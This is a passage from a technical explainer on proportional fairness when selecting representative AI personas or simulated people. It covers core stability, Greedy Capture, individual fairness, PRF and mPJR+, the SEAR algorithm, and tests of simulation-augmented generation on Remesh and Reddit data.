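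One reply is to learn the groups from the preferences, as Gopinadh and colleagues did. Their clusters matched the true groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.44, where 0 is expected from random grouping and 1 is a perfect match. Learned clusters can also repeat the neglect they are meant to prevent. If the developer of Example A finds two clusters by minimising average error, the 100 people at 30 share a cluster with the 450 at 10. That cluster's average error with personas at 0 and 10 is only 3.6, and no other pair of personas gives a lower worst-group error. Looking for three clusters would separate the small group, so a developer should look for more clusters than there are personas.

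Another reply is to list many overlapping groups, which Makarychev and Vakilian's algorithm allows. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 groups if each attribute can be yes, no or unspecified. Ignoring constants, log m / log log m is about 4.6 for these groups, compared with 2.7 for the 20 groups defined by single attributes. Getting enough data is therefore a bigger problem than computing. With 1,000 people, the groups that specify all ten attributes would have about one member each, and the rule would become as sensitive to outliers as worst error.

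A minimum group size prevents this. If the list contains every possible group of at least s people, whether or not they share a label, the worst-group error is the average error of the s worst-served people. The developer then needs no labels, but must choose s. In Example A, the people at 30 get a persona if s is below 200. If s is 500, the average error of the 500 worst-served people is 4 with personas at 0 and 10, compared with 9 with personas at 0 and 30, so the people at 30 get no persona. Five hundred is also n/k here, the size at which a group could object under proportional fairness.

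## What does proportional fairness guarantee a group?

Like worst-group error, proportional fairness protects groups above a minimum size without needing a list of them. Worst-group error averages the members' errors, while proportional fairness checks whether all the members would be closer to the same unchosen persona than to any chosen one. A large enough group that meets this condition is called a blocking coalition. The sets of personas that no coalition blocks make up the core, a term from game theory.

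The quota is the size a coalition must reach. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the criterion to clustering in 2019, use the Hare quota. For n people and k personas, this is n/k people, an equal share of the population for each persona. The Droop quota is lower, requiring more than n/(k + 1) people. With 1,000 people and four personas, a coalition needs 250 members under Hare and 201 under Droop. A quota of 200 would be too low, because five separate groups of 200 could each claim one of the four personas. Most clustering research uses Hare, but real elections more often use Droop (Kellerhals and Peters, 2025, *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion*).

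Some populations have no set that satisfies every coalition, so researchers also use a weaker version, the α-core. Here a group S that meets the quota blocks a set only if some unchosen persona c would bring every member more than α times closer:

α × d(i, c) < e(i) for every person i in S

With α = 2, someone who is 10 away from the nearest chosen persona would join a coalition only for a persona less than 5 away.

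### Objections without labels

A developer can check for blocking coalitions without examining each of the roughly 10^301 possible groups in a population of 1,000. For each unchosen persona, the developer counts the people who are closer to it than to any chosen one. If the count reaches the quota, those people are a blocking coalition.

A similar check measures how unfair a set is. For each unchosen persona, the developer divides every person's error by their distance from that persona, ranks the results from highest to lowest, and takes the result whose rank equals the quota. The largest of these values across all unchosen personas is the lowest α at which the set is in the α-core. With 1,000 people and 1,000 candidates, this takes about a million divisions.

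Proportional fairness doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups matter. In Example A, a list of age groups hid the 100 people at position 30. A coalition forms around a persona instead, so its members need nothing in common except that the persona suits them.

The choice of quota can greatly change how many outside supporters a group needs. The menu of honesty and autonomy that Mitic and colleagues recommend has no system devoted to safety, which about 538 of their 1,649 participants put first. Under Droop, a coalition for such a system would need 550 members, so the safety-first group would have to add only about a dozen of the roughly 420 people who put helpfulness or equity first but rank safety above honesty and autonomy. Under Hare, the coalition would need 825 members, so the group would have to add about two thirds of those 420 people.

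### Numbers count, distance doesn't

In Example A, the set with the lowest average error has personas at 0 and 10, so only the 100 people at 30 want something else. They are far below the quota, which is 500 under Hare and 334 under Droop. The set is therefore in the core, even though it leaves them 20 away from the nearest persona.

Their group has a claim of its own only when the developer chooses at least ten personas, because at ten the Hare quota falls to 100 and the Droop quota to 91. In this small example they would get the third persona anyway, because no other position would be left. In a more varied population, the developer could place all nine personas at other positions, and the 100 people would have no valid objection.

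The Hare quota doesn't protect the large groups in Example A either. If the developer chooses the personas at 0 and 30, the 450 people at 10 are 50 too few to form a coalition that can object. Under the Droop quota, the 450 people at 0 and the 450 at 10 are each numerous enough to object if left out, so the only set in the core is the one with personas at 0 and 10.

Example B has twelve people and three personas, so a coalition needs four members under either quota. Minimising average error gives one persona to each of the loners at −1000 and 1000, and leaves the five people at 0 and the five at 1 to share the third. If the shared persona is at 0, the five people at 1 block the set however large α is, because moving to an unchosen persona at 1 would cut their error from 1 to zero. Every set in the core has personas at both 0 and 1, which leaves at most one for the two loners.

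### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues choose personas with an algorithm called Greedy Capture:

1. Draw a circle of radius zero around every candidate persona, and enlarge all the circles at the same speed.
2. When a circle contains a full quota of people whom no persona has captured, choose that persona. It captures those people.
3. Keep enlarging the circles of the chosen personas, which capture anyone else they reach.
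4. Stop when nobody is left to capture.

The algorithm never chooses more than k personas, because each one captures a full quota of new people, and k + 1 quotas would exceed the population.

In Example B, the circles around 0 and 1 each contain five people at radius zero, so the algorithm chooses both personas immediately. The two loners are too few to meet the quota of four. The circle around 1 captures the loner at 1000 when its radius reaches 999, and the circle around 0 captures the other loner when its radius reaches 1000. The developer can put the one unused persona anywhere, since an extra persona never raises anyone's error and so cannot create a new objection. Placing it at either loner's position removes about half of the remaining error.

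In Example A, the result of Greedy Capture depends on the quota. Under the Hare quota of 500 people, no circle contains enough people until the radius reaches 10, when the circles around 0 and 10 each contain 900. The algorithm then chooses one of these personas for all 900 people and leaves the other unused. Under the Droop quota, it chooses both at radius zero. A developer who uses Greedy Capture should therefore normally use the Droop quota.

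### How much a coalition can still gain

Greedy Capture does not always find a set in the core, but Chen and colleagues proved that its sets are always in the (1 + √2)-core. This means that no coalition can reduce every member's distance by a factor of more than about 2.414.

Take any group that meets the quota and any unchosen persona c. Let Fay be the group member farthest from c, at distance R. When the circles reach radius R, the circle around c contains the whole group. Since the algorithm did not choose c, some other persona x must have captured a member of the group by then. Call this member Joe, and let his distance from c be t × R, where t is at most 1.

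Joe is at most R from x, so moving to c would bring him closer by a factor of at most 1/t. Fay's distance from x is at most the length of the path through c and Joe, which is at most R + tR + R, so moving to c would bring her closer by a factor of at most 2 + t.

A coalition needs both of them to gain by more than α. If Joe is far from c, he gains little, and if he is close to it, Fay gains little more than a factor of 2. The smaller of the two limits is highest when they are equal:

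1/t = 2 + t, so t = √2 − 1 and both limits are 1 + √2

Kellerhals and Peters note that the proof works for any quota at which the algorithm chooses at most k personas, so it also covers the Droop quota.

The same reasoning limits a group's error in absolute terms. Suppose a group meets the quota and all its members are within r of the same candidate. By the time the circles reach radius r, the algorithm has either chosen that candidate or captured one of the members with another persona. In the second case, the other persona is within r of the captured member and therefore within 3r of everyone in the group.

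If a group's members have identical preferences and a candidate fits them, r is zero and so is the error, however far the group is from the rest of the population. A group with widely scattered preferences gets a much weaker guarantee, because no single candidate is close to all its members.

### Why exact fairness can be impossible

Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, give a small example in which every choice fails. Three people must share one of three personas, and their distances are:

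| | Persona P | Persona Q | Persona R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloe | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ella | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Under Droop, any two of them can block. If the developer chooses P, switching to Q would halve the distance for both Chloe and Dev. From Q, switching to R would do the same for Dev and Ella, and from R, switching to P would do the same for Ella and Chloe. So for any α below 2, some majority blocks each choice. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle.

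Under the Hare quota, when only one persona is chosen, a coalition has to include everyone, so the problem disappears. It returns when there are two such trios, far apart, and three personas are chosen. The quota is then two people, and at least one trio has no more than one persona nearby, so two of its members can block. Cookson and colleagues use this method of copying the trio to prove that any such limit for the Droop quota also holds for the Hare quota.

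The paradox depends on people liking some personas more than others. If they only sorted personas into acceptable and unacceptable, and each person needed one acceptable persona, the developer could choose a set that no coalition could block. It would keep adding any persona acceptable to a full quota of people who didn't yet have one, and stop when no such persona was left.

Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that the core is never empty in a harder case, where people want as many acceptable personas as possible and a larger coalition can demand several. This had been an open question since 2017. Their proof gives each person a budget of 1 to spend on chosen personas they accept. A set is in the core if people can divide their budgets so that:

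- everyone keeps a reserve at least as large as any single payment they make;
- no chosen persona receives more than a quota in payments;
- the supporters of each unchosen persona hold less than a quota in reserve.

If a coalition demanded a different set, each member's payments and reserves for those personas would total at least one unit. But no persona could receive more than a quota, and the unchosen ones would receive less, so the coalition would be too small for its demand. Becker and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds such a set in polynomial time. A developer could use it if yes-or-no answers describe people's preferences well enough, though it ignores how good or bad each persona is.

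Some papers use "core" for a different criterion. In *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, a coalition can block if a new centre would reduce its members' total distance, even if some of them end up farther away. This criterion suits neighbours who can share the savings in distance from a new park, but chatbot users have no obvious way to compensate each other. It is also much harder to satisfy, since the best achievable factor can grow in proportion to the square root of the population even when everyone is on a line.

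### A gap that lasted seven years

In 2019 Chen and colleagues showed that a set in the 2.414-core always exists, but that sometimes no set achieves a factor below 2. Nobody narrowed this gap for general distances until June 2026, when Cookson and colleagues raised the lower limit from 2 to 2.1508.

Cookson and colleagues looked for cases with one persona and the Droop quota. For each case, they drew an arrow from every persona to any other persona that a majority would find more than α times closer. If every persona has an arrow leading away from it, following the arrows eventually leads in a circle, as with P, Q and R. They proved that a circle of m personas needs at most m types of people, which made the search small enough for a computer. The highest possible limit is 2 with three or four personas, 2.0775 with five and 2.1019 with six, so the case that gives 2.1508 must have more than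 six personas.

Two months later, *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026), by the same three researchers, settled the question for pools that include every person's position. It shows that every such pool has a set in the 2-Droop core made up only of personas at people's positions. Some of these pools have no set with a factor below 2, so the factor cannot be improved. The human-mapped pool of Nguyen and colleagues has one candidate per person and nearly meets the condition, falling short only because the candidates imitate people imperfectly.

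ChatGPT-5.6 generated the proof. It failed when the researchers first asked for a proof for any number of personas, but it solved the case of one persona. They then gave it that solution and suggested a similar strategy for the general case, which worked. The researchers verified the proof and rewrote it for clarity.

### From fractions to whole personas

The proof first allows fractions of a persona. The developer has one unit to spread over the pool, and a coalition can spread a fraction of a unit equal to its share of the population. A person's fractional error is the smallest radius around them that contains at least a certain fraction of the developer's unit, equal to the population share of the smallest group that meets the Droop quota.

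For Chloe, Dev and Ella, the smallest such group is two people, so enough means two thirds of the unit. If the developer puts a third on each persona, everyone has two thirds within a distance of 2. Chloe and Dev could pool their shares and allocate two thirds of a unit, but Chloe would need all of it on Q to get below 2, and Dev would need all of it on R. All three together would need two units and have only one. The even split is therefore stable, although putting the whole unit on any single persona is not.

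A theorem that Herbert Scarf proved in 1967 guarantees a stable fractional set for every population. It requires that overlapping coalitions can combine their plans. That is, if each coalition could achieve certain errors for its members, and the coalitions can be weighted so that the weights of each person's coalitions add up to 1, then the whole population must be able to achieve all those errors at once. The population can do this here by taking the weighted sum of the coalitions' fractional sets, which uses at most one unit and leaves everyone with enough inside their radius.

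A greedy procedure then turns the fractions into whole personas:

1. Draw a circle around each person, with their fractional error as its radius.
2. Go through the people in order, from the smallest circle to the largest.
3. Place a persona at a person's position if no candidate in their circle is also in the circle of someone already chosen.

The chosen people's circles share no candidates, and each contains more than 1/(k + 1) of the unit, so at most k people are chosen. If someone is passed over, their circle shares a candidate with the circle of someone chosen earlier, which is no larger. By the triangle inequality, a persona is therefore within twice the passed-over person's radius.

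Suppose a coalition could switch to another persona that is more than twice as close to every member. That persona would be closer to each member than their fractional error. The coalition could then have put its share of the unit on that persona and done better in the fractional version, which contradicts that version's stability.

In the trio, all three circles overlap, so the procedure places one persona, say at Chloe's position. If the distance between two people is the shortest route through a persona, Dev and Ella are both 3 away from that persona. Their best joint move is to R, which is three times closer to Dev but only 1.5 times closer to Ella.

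No efficient algorithm is known for the whole method. The rounding step is fast, but finding the solution that Scarf's theorem guarantees is PPAD-complete in general, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The special case needed here may be easier. For now, Greedy Capture has the best guarantee for large problems with general distances. If there are few candidates, the developer can calculate α for every possible set and choose the set with the lowest value.

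### Straight-line distances

*Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) proves that Greedy Capture's factor improves to 2 if distance is measured in a straight line and the developer can place a persona anywhere.

The improvement comes from the Greek geometer Apollonius's result that the points at least α times closer to one place than to another form a ball that is not centred on the closer place. On a line with a chosen persona at 0 and an unchosen one at 3, the people at least twice as close to the unchosen persona are between 2 and 6. A circle around 3 needs a radius of 3 to contain them all, but a circle around 4 needs a radius of only 2. If a persona at 4 is possible, the algorithm can capture the group earlier, before other personas capture its members from far away.

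This argument fails for a fixed pool with no candidate at 4, and for city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each question. Micha and Shah show that Greedy Capture's factor remains 2.414 with city-block distance. With straight-line distance and many dimensions, running Greedy Capture exactly is NP-hard, because there are infinitely many circles to consider. An approximate version has a factor slightly above 2.

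If all preferences lie on a line, exact fairness is always possible. The developer can go from left to right and place a persona at every (n/k)th person. Fewer than n/k people are then between any two neighbouring personas, and only those people could prefer a new persona placed there.

| Pool and distance | Factor at which a set always exists | Factor below which a set may not exist | Factor of the best efficient algorithm |
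|---|---|---|---|
| Any pool, any distance | 2.414 | 2.1508 | 2.414 |
| Pool includes every person's position | 2 | 2 | 2.414 |
| Personas anywhere, straight-line distance | 2 | 1.155 | Slightly above 2 |
| Personas anywhere on a line | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Tests on real data

These factors describe the worst cases. Chen and colleagues also tested their methods on three data sets: measurements of 150 iris flowers, medical records of 768 diabetes patients, and KDD, a large collection of network traffic. They compared Greedy Capture with k-means++, a standard method for minimising squared error. They also tested Local Capture, which starts with any set of personas and looks for a blocking coalition. If it finds one, it adds the persona the coalition wants and removes the persona in the set that serves the fewest people.

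On the flowers, k-means++ produced exactly fair sets, with about the same squared error as Local Capture. On the diabetes records, k-means++ was not always exactly fair, while Local Capture came very close to exact fairness with a somewhat higher squared error. Fairness and low squared error clearly conflicted on KDD, where k-means++ was far less fair than Local Capture but had a far lower squared error.

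Most of the KDD records belong to a few common types of traffic, and a small number have extreme values. This resembles Example B, where minimizing squared error assigns personas to outliers and leaves large groups to share the rest. Ordinary clustering can therefore happen to be fair when the data have clear clusters of similar size. None of the three data sets contains preferences, so a developer would need to calculate α for their own population.

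### A guarantee for each person

A set in the α-core ensures that at least one member of any potential coalition has little to gain, but the definition does not mention the other members. Individual fairness, which Jung, Kannan and Lutz proposed in 2020, applies to everyone. Let r(i) be the distance within which person i finds n/k people, including themselves. A set is β-individually fair if:

e(i) ≤ β × r(i) for every person i

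In Example B, n/k is 4. At least four people are at position 1, so r is zero for each of them and they must have a persona that fits exactly. For the person at 1000, the nearest three others are 999 away, so an error of 999 is acceptable. In Example A with two personas, the people at 30 must go a distance of 20 to reach 500 people, counting themselves, so an error of 20 is acceptable for them. Individual fairness therefore gives the same result as the core in both examples.

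No method can always achieve β = 1, but Greedy Capture always achieves β = 2 if the pool includes every person's position. When the circle around a person's position reaches radius r(i), it contains a Hare quota of people. Either the algorithm chooses that position, or another persona has already captured one of those people from at most r(i) away. That persona is at most 2 × r(i) from the person at the center.

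Kellerhals and Peters (2023) prove in *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* that the two criteria are nearly equivalent for such pools. Any set in the α-core is (1 + α)-individually fair. The n/k people nearest to Ana could all move to a persona at her position. They do not block a set in the α-core, so at least one of them, at a distance s from Ana, has an error of at most α × s. That neighbour's persona is at most s + αs from Ana, which is at most (1 + α) × r(Ana) because s is at most r(Ana).

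Conversely, any β-individually fair set is in the 2β-core. Suppose a coalition wants persona c, and its farthest member is R away from c. Everyone else in the coalition is within 2R of that member, so the member's r is at most 2R and their error is at most 2βR. Moving to c would therefore reduce that member's error by a factor of at most 2β. If the pool contains only people's positions, the factor improves to 1 + β. Kellerhals and Peters show by example that none of these conversions can be tightened.

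A practical advantage of individual fairness is that r depends only on the population and the number of personas. A developer could therefore calculate an upper limit on each person's error, and see who would have the weakest guarantee, before choosing any personas.

A pool of prompts or finished models may have no candidate at a person's position. *Relationships and Connections between Definitions of Metric Proportional Representation* (Kalayci and Kempe, 2026) extends individual fairness to any pool by redefining r. A person's r becomes the smallest distance such that at least n/k people are all within r of both that person and the same candidate. The conversions to and from the core still hold, with factors of 1 + α and 2β.

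Suppose 300 of 1,000 people have identical preferences, far from everyone else's, and the developer will choose five personas. The group is well above the quota of 200, so if a candidate fits them exactly, their r is zero and they are certain to get it. If the nearest candidate is 8 away, their r is 8, and no selection rule can bring their error below that. Only a wider pool of candidates could.

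## Should a larger group get more than one persona?

The core guarantees a large enough group one suitable persona, but it never guarantees a second. Suppose a developer chooses 100 personas for 10,000 people, of whom 9,900 share one set of preferences and 100 share another. The developer could choose one persona for the 9,900 and 99 for the 100, such as 99 simulated people who all hold the same view. Everyone then has a persona that fits exactly, so no unchosen persona would fit anyone better. The set is therefore in the core, even though 1 per cent of the people have 99 per cent of the personas.

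Average error, worst error and worst-group error are also zero for this set, because they depend only on each person's distance from the nearest persona. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (Aziz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a milder example, with 11 personas for 10,000 people at one position and 1,000 at another. The core permits one persona for the 10,000 and ten for the 1,000, although an allocation proportional to group size would give ten to the larger group and one to the smaller.

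### Where numbers count

The 99 copies do no harm on a menu, where each user needs only one good option. On a panel with equal votes, they outvote everyone else, as in the case that Jerrett and Anshelevich describe. If the large group had only one persona, Chamberlin and Courant's weights would correct the totals by giving it 99 per cent of the vote. One persona is enough if the group's members are identical, but 9,900 real people would disagree about many details, and a single persona could not show those disagreements. A slate can mislead its readers, or a model that merges the statements, in the same way. Kellerhals and Peters also consider several nearby representatives most fitting when the representatives have voting power.

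*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a developer can reduce many annotators' rankings of possible answers to k rankings, for example to build a "jury" of k reward models that vote. The same ranking can appear several times, since a group three times the quota should have three votes even if its members agree completely. If t quotas of annotators have the same few favourites, in any order, one of the paper's conditions requires at least t of the k rankings to put those favourites on top. This condition can always be met, but it is not always possible to preserve the balance of opinion between every pair of answers.

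Choosing people at random gives each group its proportional share only on average. In any single draw of ten people, a group with 30 per cent of the population has about a 38 per cent chance of getting fewer than three places. Ebadian and Micha study this problem for citizens' panels in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), using a version of the core that considers each person's q closest representatives instead of only the closest. They show that a plain lottery can produce panels far from this core for almost any q. Their alternative still gives everyone the same chance of selection, but it first divides the population into clusters of nearby people and makes sure that every possible panel includes someone from each cluster.

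### A claim to several personas

Aziz and colleagues propose a condition called Proportionally Representative Fairness (PRF), which applies to any group of at least ℓ × n/k people, or ℓ Hare quotas. If the pool has at least ℓ candidates that are within a distance r of every member, then at least ℓ of the chosen personas must each be within r of at least one member. If the pool has fewer than ℓ such candidates, the requirement drops to the number it has.

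In the opening example, the 9,900 people make up 99 quotas and r is zero. If the pool has 99 candidates that fit them exactly, the group is entitled to 99 personas.

He, Vollen and Elkind (2026), in *Check, Please*, strengthen PRF to a condition called mPJR+, short for metric proportional justified representation plus. A group no longer needs to have ℓ candidates in common. It can base its claim on a single unchosen one. For every unchosen persona c and every group S of at least ℓ × n/k people:

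at least ℓ chosen personas are within r of some member of S, where r is the largest distance from c to any member of S

Suppose three personas serve six people, so the quota is two. Four of the people are 1 away from an unchosen persona, Z. Three of these four are also 1 away from a chosen persona, X. The fourth is 2 away from X, and all four are 2 away from the other two chosen personas. Under PRF, the four have no claim to a second persona, because Z is the only candidate within 1 of them all. Under mPJR+ they do, because they make up two quotas, Z is within 1 of each of them, and X is the only chosen persona within 1 of any of them.

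Both conditions protect a group as a whole rather than each of its members. A group of four quotas might have four personas that are all close to the same member and far from everyone else. A stricter rule would require at least one person in the group to have ℓ personas within r, but He and colleagues note that for some populations no set of personas satisfies it.

This looseness makes mPJR+ always achievable, unlike exact membership of the core. Two of Chloe, Dev and Ella would always rather switch to another persona. If the developer chooses P, Chloe and Dev both prefer Q, which is 1 from Chloe and 2 from Dev. But the condition requires only that some chosen persona be within 2 of at least one of them, and P is exactly 2 from Chloe, so neither PRF nor mPJR+ treats their preference for Q as a violation. Aziz and colleagues prove that every set satisfying PRF is in the 2.414-core, which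 limits the loss. Since mPJR+ implies PRF, it has the same guarantee, which for a general pool is as good as that of Greedy Capture.

### Paying for personas

Greedy Capture itself can violate both conditions. Once a persona has captured a group, the group has no further say, even if it is many times larger than the quota. Aziz and colleagues' Spatial Expanding Approval Rule (SEAR) charges people for each persona instead:

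1. Give each person a budget of 1.
2. Enlarge circles around all the candidates at the same speed, as in Greedy Capture.
3. When the people inside an unchosen candidate's circle have at least n/k left between them, choose that candidate and deduct exactly n/k from their budgets.
4. Continue until there are k personas.

The n people start with a total of n units of money and each persona costs n/k, so the money runs out exactly when the developer has chosen k personas. In the opening example, the group of 9,900 can afford 99 personas at radius zero and the group of 100 can afford one.

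To see why SEAR satisfies mPJR+, take a group of ℓ quotas and an unchosen persona c whose distance from the farthest member is r. When the circles reach radius r, the circle around c contains the whole group. If the members had contributed to fewer than ℓ personas by then, they would have used at most ℓ − 1 quotas and would have at least one left, enough to select c. Since c was not selected, members of the group must have contributed to at least ℓ personas, each within r of the member who contributed.

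*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which k-means fails the condition. Four people are at (0, 0), one is at (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1). Each person is also a candidate, and the developer chooses three personas. K-means puts one persona at each position, which brings the squared error to zero. But the quota is two people per persona, so the four people at (0, 0) should have two personas at their position.

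With SEAR, the four people at (0, 0) have a combined budget of 4 and immediately buy two personas there for 2 each. The other two people have 1 each, so they can buy a persona only when both are inside the same circle. A circle around a remaining candidate at (0, 0) includes them both at radius 1, while a circle around either of their own positions would need a radius of about 1.41. SEAR therefore puts the third persona at (0, 0) as well.

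This result satisfies mPJR+ but is a poor menu, because two people are 1 away from every persona, whereas k-means gave everyone an exact fit. Putting two personas at (0, 0) and one at (1, 0) also satisfies mPJR+. The large group still gets two personas, and only one person has any error. A developer who wants proportional numbers of personas can therefore look for the set with the lowest average error among those that satisfy mPJR+, instead of accepting SEAR's result.

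SEAR also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who is sure that others will spend their budgets on a popular persona can hide their own liking for it and save their budget for another. Aziz and colleagues prove that every rule that satisfies PRF, not only SEAR, sometimes rewards a person for lying, even with two personas.

### Equal constituencies

In 1995, the political scientist Burt Monroe proposed a simpler way to give large groups more seats. Like Chamberlin and Courant's rule, Monroe's minimises total misrepresentation, but it also requires every committee member to represent the same number of voters, give or take one. If we apply the rule to personas and measure misrepresentation by distance instead of rank, each persona serves one quota of n/k people. A group of 99 quotas therefore needs 99 personas if all its members are to be served from within the group.

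In the six-person example, Monroe's rule selects a set of personas that satisfies mPJR+. Each persona serves two people, and the total error is lowest, at about 1.41, when two personas are at (0, 0) and the third is at either of the other positions.

Equal constituencies can also split a group that deserves a persona. Kraiczy and colleagues show this for balanced k-means, a version of k-means with clusters of equal size. In their example, nine people share three personas. Three people are at a central position, and two are at each of three outer positions, which are evenly spaced around the centre at distance 1. The best balanced clusters each combine one central person with the two people at an outer position. Each cluster's mean is closer to the outer position, so its persona goes there. The three central people have identical preferences and make up a full quota, but none of them has a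 persona that fits.

Monroe's rule makes the same choice. Personas at the three outer positions give a total error of 3, since each central person is 1 from their persona. A persona at the centre would serve the three central people perfectly, but the six outer people would have to share two personas in groups of three. Two of them would have to use a persona at another outer position, about 1.73 away, for a total of 3.46. Without the requirement of equal constituencies, those two could use the central persona and the total would be 2. The requirement gives large groups their share of personas, but here it leaves the central group without one.

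### Checking a set

A developer who prefers k-means or another familiar method can use it first and then check the result. He and colleagues prove that checking PRF is coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The stricter condition, mPJR+, is easier to check because every violation involves one particular unchosen persona. Their general method takes polynomial time but is too slow for large populations, so they offer a faster one for small k:

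1. Pick an unchosen persona c, a radius r and some subset of the chosen personas.
2. Count the people who are within r of c but more than r from every chosen persona outside the subset.
3. If the subset has j personas and the count is at least j + 1 quotas, the set fails, because those people have at most j chosen personas within r.

The developer repeats this for every c, every subset and every radius at which the circle around c reaches another person. Ten personas have 1,024 subsets, which is manageable, but 30 have more than a billion.

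For larger sets, He and colleagues suggest checking only the ℓ quotas of people closest to each unchosen persona, for each ℓ from 1 to k. This check takes about as long as sorting the population by distance from each candidate. A set that passes may still violate mPJR+, but every group of ℓ quotas then has ℓ chosen personas within 3r instead of r.

They tried both checks on random sets of five personas, drawn for artificial populations of 20 to 100 people in four to six clusters. Depending on the population, between 10.3 and 49.4 per cent of the sets satisfied mPJR+, and between 10.5 and 54.4 per cent passed the shorter check. The shorter check therefore caught most violations. Because random sets can satisfy mPJR+, a high pass rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random sets.

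### Simulated people who inform an answer

The number of personas each group gets matters in simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), which Smitha Milli and colleagues propose in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (2026) for questions about what people should do or think. They argue that the main danger with these questions is that a model steers users towards a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. A model using SAGE picks a reference population, which the user may be able to change, and asks simulated members for their views. It then combines their replies into one answer and tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the answer is.

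Asking thousands of simulated people would make every answer slow and expensive. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore choose about ten for each question, and need to choose them without first hearing everyone's answer:

1. A fairly cheap model predicts the position of each simulated person's answer in a space of viewpoints.
2. SEAR chooses k people using the predicted positions.
3. Only those k simulated people answer the question.

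The positions come from an embedding model trained so that people tend to agree with answers close to their own. This should reduce the risk of grouping answers by wording instead of opinion. Kraiczy and colleagues also found a faster way to run SEAR. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so choosing from about a thousand people is practical for each question.

Their main theorem shows how errors weaken the guarantee. It treats each person's preferences and each answer as a direction in space. A person's reward from an answer is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at a right angle. Let α be the largest angle between any person's real preferences and their simulation's answer, and let η be the largest angle between any predicted answer and the actual one. If all the members of a group of ℓ quotas are within an angle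 β of an unchosen answer, then at least ℓ of the chosen answers are within this angle of some member:

β + 2α + 4η

Prediction error counts four times because it can misplace the group's members and the unchosen answer when SEAR runs, then a member and a chosen answer when the real answers arrive. If β is 20 degrees, α is 10 and η is 5, the total is 60 degrees. A group whose members would all get a reward of at least 0.94 from the unchosen answer is then guaranteed only answers that give some member 0.5. Because α and η are maximums over everyone in the pool, one badly simulated person can make the guarantee much weaker.

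### The test on Remesh and Reddit

Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on political opinions and personal advice. The political data came from a session on Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on each other's. In the session, 310 Americans, recruited to match the country's demographics, discussed the 2024 campus protests. The researchers simulated each person with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose prompt contained the person's demographic details, written opinions and votes. The session had only four questions, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 1,000 more on related topics for training and testing.

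The advice came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The collection has 992 posts and 4,567 users. The simulator, HumanLM, was trained to match the emotions and stances in users' real comments. Because checking mPJR+ is slow, the researchers evaluated only 300 of these users.

Kraiczy and colleagues compared SEAR with k-means, which also used the predicted positions, and with random choice. For each method, they measured the share of test questions on which the chosen answers satisfied mPJR+. SEAR had the highest share for every k from 3 to 10 on both data sets. All three methods did worse as k increased. They suggest this is because a larger k gives smaller groups a claim, and prediction errors matter more for small groups. When SEAR used the actual answers of the whole pool instead of predictions, it satisfied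 mPJR+ every time, as it is guaranteed to do.

SEAR is designed to satisfy mPJR+ and k-means is not, so the comparison mainly shows that the predictions are accurate enough to preserve some of SEAR's advantage. A pass rate also doesn't distinguish a set that narrowly fails from one that leaves out half the population. The test measures how well the chosen answers represent the simulated answers, not the opinions of the real people, and on Reddit the two can differ greatly. Most real comments in the data side with the person asking, and when a real user judged that person to be in the wrong, HumanLM produced the opposite judgement 87 per cent of the time.

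### Four votes for yes

One Remesh question was whether pension fund managers should be legally allowed to consider ethical or political factors, even if doing so might slightly reduce returns. About 80 per cent of the simulated people said yes. The researchers chose four answers, so a group needed 25 per cent of the simulated people to be entitled to one, and the dissenters were too few.

SEAR chose four supporters, who all gave much the same reasons, and its set satisfied mPJR+. The k-means set had three supporters and one dissenter, the random set had two of each, and neither satisfied mPJR+. Kraiczy and colleagues explain that these methods picked outliers from the minority and underrepresented the dense majority.

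This explanation is incomplete for the k-means set. The supporters made up about 3.2 quotas, which entitled them to three personas, and they had three. Only the whole population was entitled to four, and it always gets them here because the personas are chosen from the population. At least one of the three chosen supporters must therefore also have been too far from the densest part of the majority. A set with one dissenter and three better-placed supporters could have satisfied mPJR+.

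Fairness therefore did not require a fourth supporter; SEAR chose one because it always spends everyone's whole budget. The dissenters had about 0.8 of a quota between them, and all of it went towards personas who disagreed with them. An answer based on these four personas would not show the user that a fifth of the population objects, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to show the range of opinion. With five personas, the quota would fall to 20 per cent, about the size of the dissenting group.

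Another question was whether students should be allowed to set up protest encampments on university property. K-means chose four opponents, a set that failed mPJR+. SEAR chose two opponents, one supporter, and one person who called the issue a grey area but would allow encampments that caused no disruption. SEAR's set passed, as did a random set of three opponents and one supporter.

### How many people to simulate

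Even a perfect choice from the pool represents only the people in the pool. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a random sample can stand in for a much larger population if the guarantee is relaxed in two ways. A group must exceed its quotas by a margin ε, so it needs at least ℓ/k + ε of the population to claim ℓ personas. And if its members are within an angle β of a shared answer, the chosen answers need only be within 4β of some member. For a population of N people and a probability of failure of at most δ, the sample needs this many people:

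n = ln(2kN/δ) / (2ε²)

To derive this, take any person and the people nearest to them who together make up ℓ/k + ε of the population. The probability that less than ℓ/k of the sample comes from this neighbourhood is at most 2e^(−2nε²), by a standard inequality for random samples. There are at most kN such neighbourhoods, one for each person and each ℓ. Multiplying this bound by kN and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

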